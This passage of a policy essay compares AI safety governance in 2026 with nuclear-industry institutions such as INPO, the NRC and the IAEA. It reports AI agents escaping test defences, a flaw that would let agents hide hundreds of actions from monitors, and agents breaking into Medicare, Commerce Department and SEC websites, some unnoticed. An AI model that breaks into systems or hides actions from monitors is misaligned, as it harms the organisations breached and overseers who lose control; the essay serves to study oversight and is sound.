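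OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of agents attack its defences, and they escaped through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found more weaknesses in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

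The pauses are evidence that competing companies can sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI said that its changes had delayed its research at significant cost, and both companies acted before California sued. Anthropic had also frozen its training tasks in April, without pressure from a public scandal. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. At Peach Bottom, the nuclear regulator made that decision, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

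According to Axios, OpenAI was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra, in late August while it re-evaluated its safety practices. People therefore still decide when to release a model, but they can decide well only if their tests show how it will behave, and Anthropic's tests had missed how serious the problem with Mythos 5 was.

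## Could AI companies and governments build comparable institutions?

In the autumn of 2026, two writers proposed that AI companies answer to one another, as reactor owners do through INPO, instead of each deciding alone when its work is safe. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed this in the Los Angeles Times in September. He sits on an INPO advisory board, so he knows the institute well but isn't a neutral judge of it. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* made a similar case in October.

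Victor says regulation does two jobs. The first is to learn about new risks and pass on the lessons, and the second is to make binding rules and punish companies that break them. INPO does the first, which he thinks is what AI executives mean when they ask for regulation. He would start a similar body for AI with a few big companies working in the United States and add others later.

Reactor companies lend INPO many of its inspectors. Victor expects AI companies to resist this, because they would be sending key engineers and possibly trade secrets to their rivals. He would instead hire permanent staff from among the engineers who worry about keeping AI under control, and pay them enough to stay. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems already work for the companies that build them. Inspectors who hope to return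 to those companies would have a reason to be lenient.

Bhardwaj calls the AI companies "hostages of one another", echoing the title of Rees's book on INPO. Reactor owners feared for their shared reputation, but Bhardwaj also means that when one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. Fear for the industry's reputation encourages companies to police one another, so an INPO for AI could work only if that fear were stronger than the fear of falling behind, which encourages them to copy the most reckless company.

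### How AI companies compare with reactor owners

INPO had several advantages, and frontier AI companies have only some of them.

| Condition | American reactor companies | Frontier AI companies in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | An accident at one plant could turn the public against them all | Executives fear the same, but customers can switch to a rival | Partly |
| Few companies | 26 in 2010, all under one government | About five in the United States, and others in China | In the United States |
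| Similar technology | Mostly two types of water-cooled reactor, which run for decades | Similar methods, but secret details and frequent new models | Partly |
| Little direct competition | Most served their own regions | Fierce competition for customers, staff and investors | No |
| Insurers | Better INPO grades mean lower premiums | No INPO grades for insurers to use | Not yet |
| A regulator with power | The NRC can close a plant | Europe has formal powers, while American powers are unclear | Partly |

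AI executives seem to fear a shared disaster. Futurism's *Blast Radius* cites a report in *The Economist* that they worry a Chernobyl-style event could damage the whole field's reputation. But an AI company might gain customers from a rival's accident if the public blamed only the rival. Reactor owners in 1979 had no such prospect, because most households couldn't change their electricity company, so an accident at one plant only harmed the other owners.

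Governments can create a shared fate among companies by law. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has made American reactor owners help pay for one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible, every owner must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, or about $15 billion in total for some 95 reactors. A similar law for AI would give each company a financial reason to ask what its rivals were doing. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's total liability, which critics call a subsidy.

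Private insurers will probably be slower to help. They have few large AI claims to learn from, and in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

The small number of AI companies makes agreement easier but each refusal more serious. If five companies were equally dangerous, one refusal would leave a fifth of the risk without peer review, whereas a refusal by an average reactor company in 2010 would have left less than 4 per cent. In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor said that Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI seemed keen on self-regulation, while Meta and perhaps Microsoft seemed less keen.

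Victor also acknowledged that his comparison is incomplete, because INPO deals with the risks of operating a known technology, while some of the worst AI risks come from inventing a new one. Inspections every two years, like INPO's, would miss several generations of AI models, including research models that a company never releases. An AI equivalent of INPO would have to monitor models during training.

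Competition is the hardest condition to change. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) blames a "broken incentive structure" in which every developer tells itself that someone else will build the technology if it doesn't. A pact to slow down would remove that excuse, but The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks whether American antitrust law would allow one. Companies can usually share safety lessons legally, but an agreement to delay products looks much more like a cartel, so Congress might have to permit it explicitly.

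### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI companies' closest equivalent to INPO's inspectors so far is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. The six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customers' data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

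Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors that bank regulators station in the largest banks. The NRC also bases inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant. Its rules require the plant to give them free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Amodei's idea therefore matches an existing nuclear regulation almost word for word. But the NRC's inspectors work for an agency that can close the plant, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Victor thinks embedded evaluators lack the independence that INPO has.

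Even inspectors with legal powers can miss a serious problem, as the NRC's did at Davis-Besse.

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a useful estimate. With deep access to the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. But according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this down, and METR said the removed material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The published result also agreed with what Anthropic had been saying, so it is a weaker test of METR's independence than a finding the company disputed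 would be.

OpenAI's version is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

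In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it has to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

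That restriction matters because people often leave their biggest worries out of written records. At Peach Bottom, staff described worse problems than managers had disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026) fairly concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI chose credible assessors and useful questions but did not keep Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions. INPO's grades have consequences because insurers and other chief executives see them. METR's reports are public, but nobody has to act on them.

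### What governments can order

Two and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
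2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The second and fourth layers resemble the IAEA experts' 1991 recommendation that nuclear companies have a separate safety unit that reports to senior management. The AI companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could develop into an AI equivalent of INPO.

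The accord creates no legal duties and has no means of enforcement, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish anyone. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and ignore the report if it was still bad.

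Voluntary rules sometimes become binding later, and the White House accord allows for this: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the change can be slow. American electricity companies set up a council in 1968 to make the grid more reliable, after a blackout across the north-east. Its standards stayed voluntary for 37 years. Congress made them enforceable only after an even larger blackout, in 2003, cut power to about 50 million people.

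INPO had the backing of the NRC, a government regulator. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the threat of government action is weak. In September Trump called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*.

Yet his administration had already intervened forcefully that summer. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the administration's AI Action Plan, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that in June the government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Ball thinks the government's officially voluntary testing programme was really a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials in charge. The federal centre for testing AI had few technical experts, and much of its staff had reportedly received orders to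 stop work.

These events suggest that the American government can stop a release but can't reliably judge when it should. Reactor owners knew roughly what would make the NRC close a plant, so they had a reason to fix problems first. An AI company that can't predict what officials will object to has more reason to spend money on lobbying than on safety.

The European Union has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models, test the models itself and order a company to withdraw one from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission influence over companies that want European customers, but it can't stop a training run in the United States. Its rules also may not cover a research model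 that a company has not released, like the ones behind several of the 2026 attacks.

In the United States, California requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and Illinois has an audit law. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require annual independent audits of large developers. The very largest would also have to hire verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety plans were good enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The article warns that a shortage of qualified verifiers could keep new companies out of the market.

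This design could combine an expert private body with a government that has real power. Nuclear regulation already does so in one area. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball also prefers private verification, because he doubts that any single licensing agency could cover all of AI's risks or resist political pressure. The main danger is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, who might then compete by being lenient. Government licensing would reduce that danger only if the Commerce Department were willing to revoke licences.

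### Reporting accidents and measuring safety culture

INPO can spread lessons only if companies admit what went wrong. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach before it told the Australian government, which depended on the foreign company to disclose it. Until then, the government couldn't warn anyone or check what the agents had reached. Agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Görgen says OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions.

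The Australian and American cases need different remedies. A legal deadline can shorten the delay after a company learns of a breach, but it doesn't help with breaches the company hasn't noticed. Those require better monitoring or an outsider who looks through the records.

American reactor operators must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. California's AI law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts mainly if it kills or injures someone, so a model that broke into a website without hurting anyone might not qualify.

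Governments have dealt with a similar problem in reporting nuclear accidents across borders. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, countries adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly if an accident could send dangerous radiation into their territory. A convention on AI break-ins could include the same duty without settling the harder questions about who may build which AI systems. But a convention binds only governments, so each country would still have to require its own companies to report break-ins.

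Measuring the culture that leads people to report problems is harder. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are claims in a lawsuit, and counting incidents is a poor way to measure culture because a company that searches its records carefully, as Anthropic did, will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

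An INPO for AI could give every company's staff the same anonymous survey, as Morrow and colleagues did at American nuclear plants, and compare the answers with what went wrong in the following year. Their study covered 63 sites, so a correlation of about 0.25 was statistically significant, but a study of five companies would need a correlation of at least 0.88. Comparing teams within companies would work better, but it would require access that outsiders have only begun to get.

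### An AI version of the IAEA

More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. The usual model for such an agency is the IAEA, which took a long time to create.

| Year | Event | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The United Nations sets up an Atomic Energy Commission, which debates the Baruch Plan | 1 |
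| 1957 | The IAEA opens | 3 |
| 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes into force | 6, counting Israel |

If AI followed the same timetable, an agency first proposed in 2026 would open in 2037 and get its main treaty in 2050.

The Baruch Plan failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether international controls or nuclear disarmament should come first. The plan was based on an American report of March 1946, which argued that inspectors alone could not stop countries from misusing their own nuclear plants. The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan in June, added that countries which broke the rules should face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet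 Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical plans for international control can attract wide support when a technology seems dangerous enough, though some of that support may be shallow or cynical. They also found that secrecy can do harm. Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt an offer from a country that was still building bombs and keeping most of its nuclear knowledge secret.

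The same dispute over whether inspections or limits should come first could easily arise over AI. The United States would probably want reliable inspections before it gave up any of its lead, while China would have little reason to open its data centres to inspectors unless American companies accepted limits first. A series of small exchanges that each side could check would require less trust than a single comprehensive agreement.

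Countries without frontier companies have a different complaint. *Kicking down the AI ladder*, in The New Indian Express, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the privileges of the countries that already had the bomb, and predicts that the AI leaders' rules will do the same for them. India refused to join the treaty, built the bomb and faced decades of restrictions on nuclear trade before receiving an exemption in 2008. Other governments could conclude that they are better off building first and negotiating later.

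LaForge and Orr suggest that such countries, including India, Japan, Brazil and the European Union's members, could gain influence now by opening their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and testing before release. Because AI companies need foreign customers, this would give these countries leverage that governments lacked over the nuclear superpowers, which did not depend on selling their bombs abroad. The approach would work less well against a company that earned most of its money at home or gave its models away.

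The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, who warned that a body modelled on the IAEA might not suit AI, partly because private companies lead its development. The report's policy options include small steps such as shared ways to report incidents. The 1986 convention suggests that countries can agree on a step this narrow within months, at least soon after a frightening event.

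### Waiting for a disaster

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned in an interview published on 3 November 2026 that AI could soon cause a crisis on the scale of Chernobyl, according to Khaama Press. His examples were a cyberattack on power supplies and a week-long failure of the financial system. He thought such a crisis might force governments to pay closer attention. He wants a regulator, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would make companies show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before they release it.

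That agency's history supports him. American drug companies did not have to show that a new medicine was safe until 1938, the year after a poisonous syrup killed about 100 people.

But people have sometimes built safeguards before anyone was hurt. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions. In 1976, when there had still been no known accident, the National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants. Victor recommends looking at cases like this for the risks of invention, which INPO doesn't cover.

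Biologists had much less to lose from a pause than AI companies do, and most of them depended on government money. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 per cent of which it can't cancel. A company with commitments that large needs its income to keep growing, so even a short pause could be very expensive.

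Hinton's examples are disasters that people could recover from. If an AI disaster might be unrecoverable, governments that wait for one before acting risk being too late. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious disaster has a 10 per cent chance of being unrecoverable. The risk is then 10 per cent if governments act after the first disaster, but about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³) if they need three, as the nuclear industry had at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

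The Common Dreams article concludes that liability and insurance can't be enough, because both assume that someone will be there afterwards to pay and be paid. It calls on Congress to require a licence and independent tests, and to create a legal power to halt development in advance. People who think an unrecoverable disaster is very unlikely can reply that licensing would delay useful medicines and protect big companies from competition. Ball adds that licensing would concentrate too much power over a general-purpose technology. The disagreement is mostly about how likely the worst case is, which can't be determined from accident records in time to prevent it.

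Three Mile Island led reactor owners to found INPO, but Victor doubts that any AI escape so far has been frightening enough to have the same effect. Instead of waiting for a more frightening escape, AI companies could agree now on which events would oblige all of them to stop and investigate, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's systems or a breach that goes unnoticed for more than a week. They are more likely to agree on strict terms before anyone knows which company will have to stop first.
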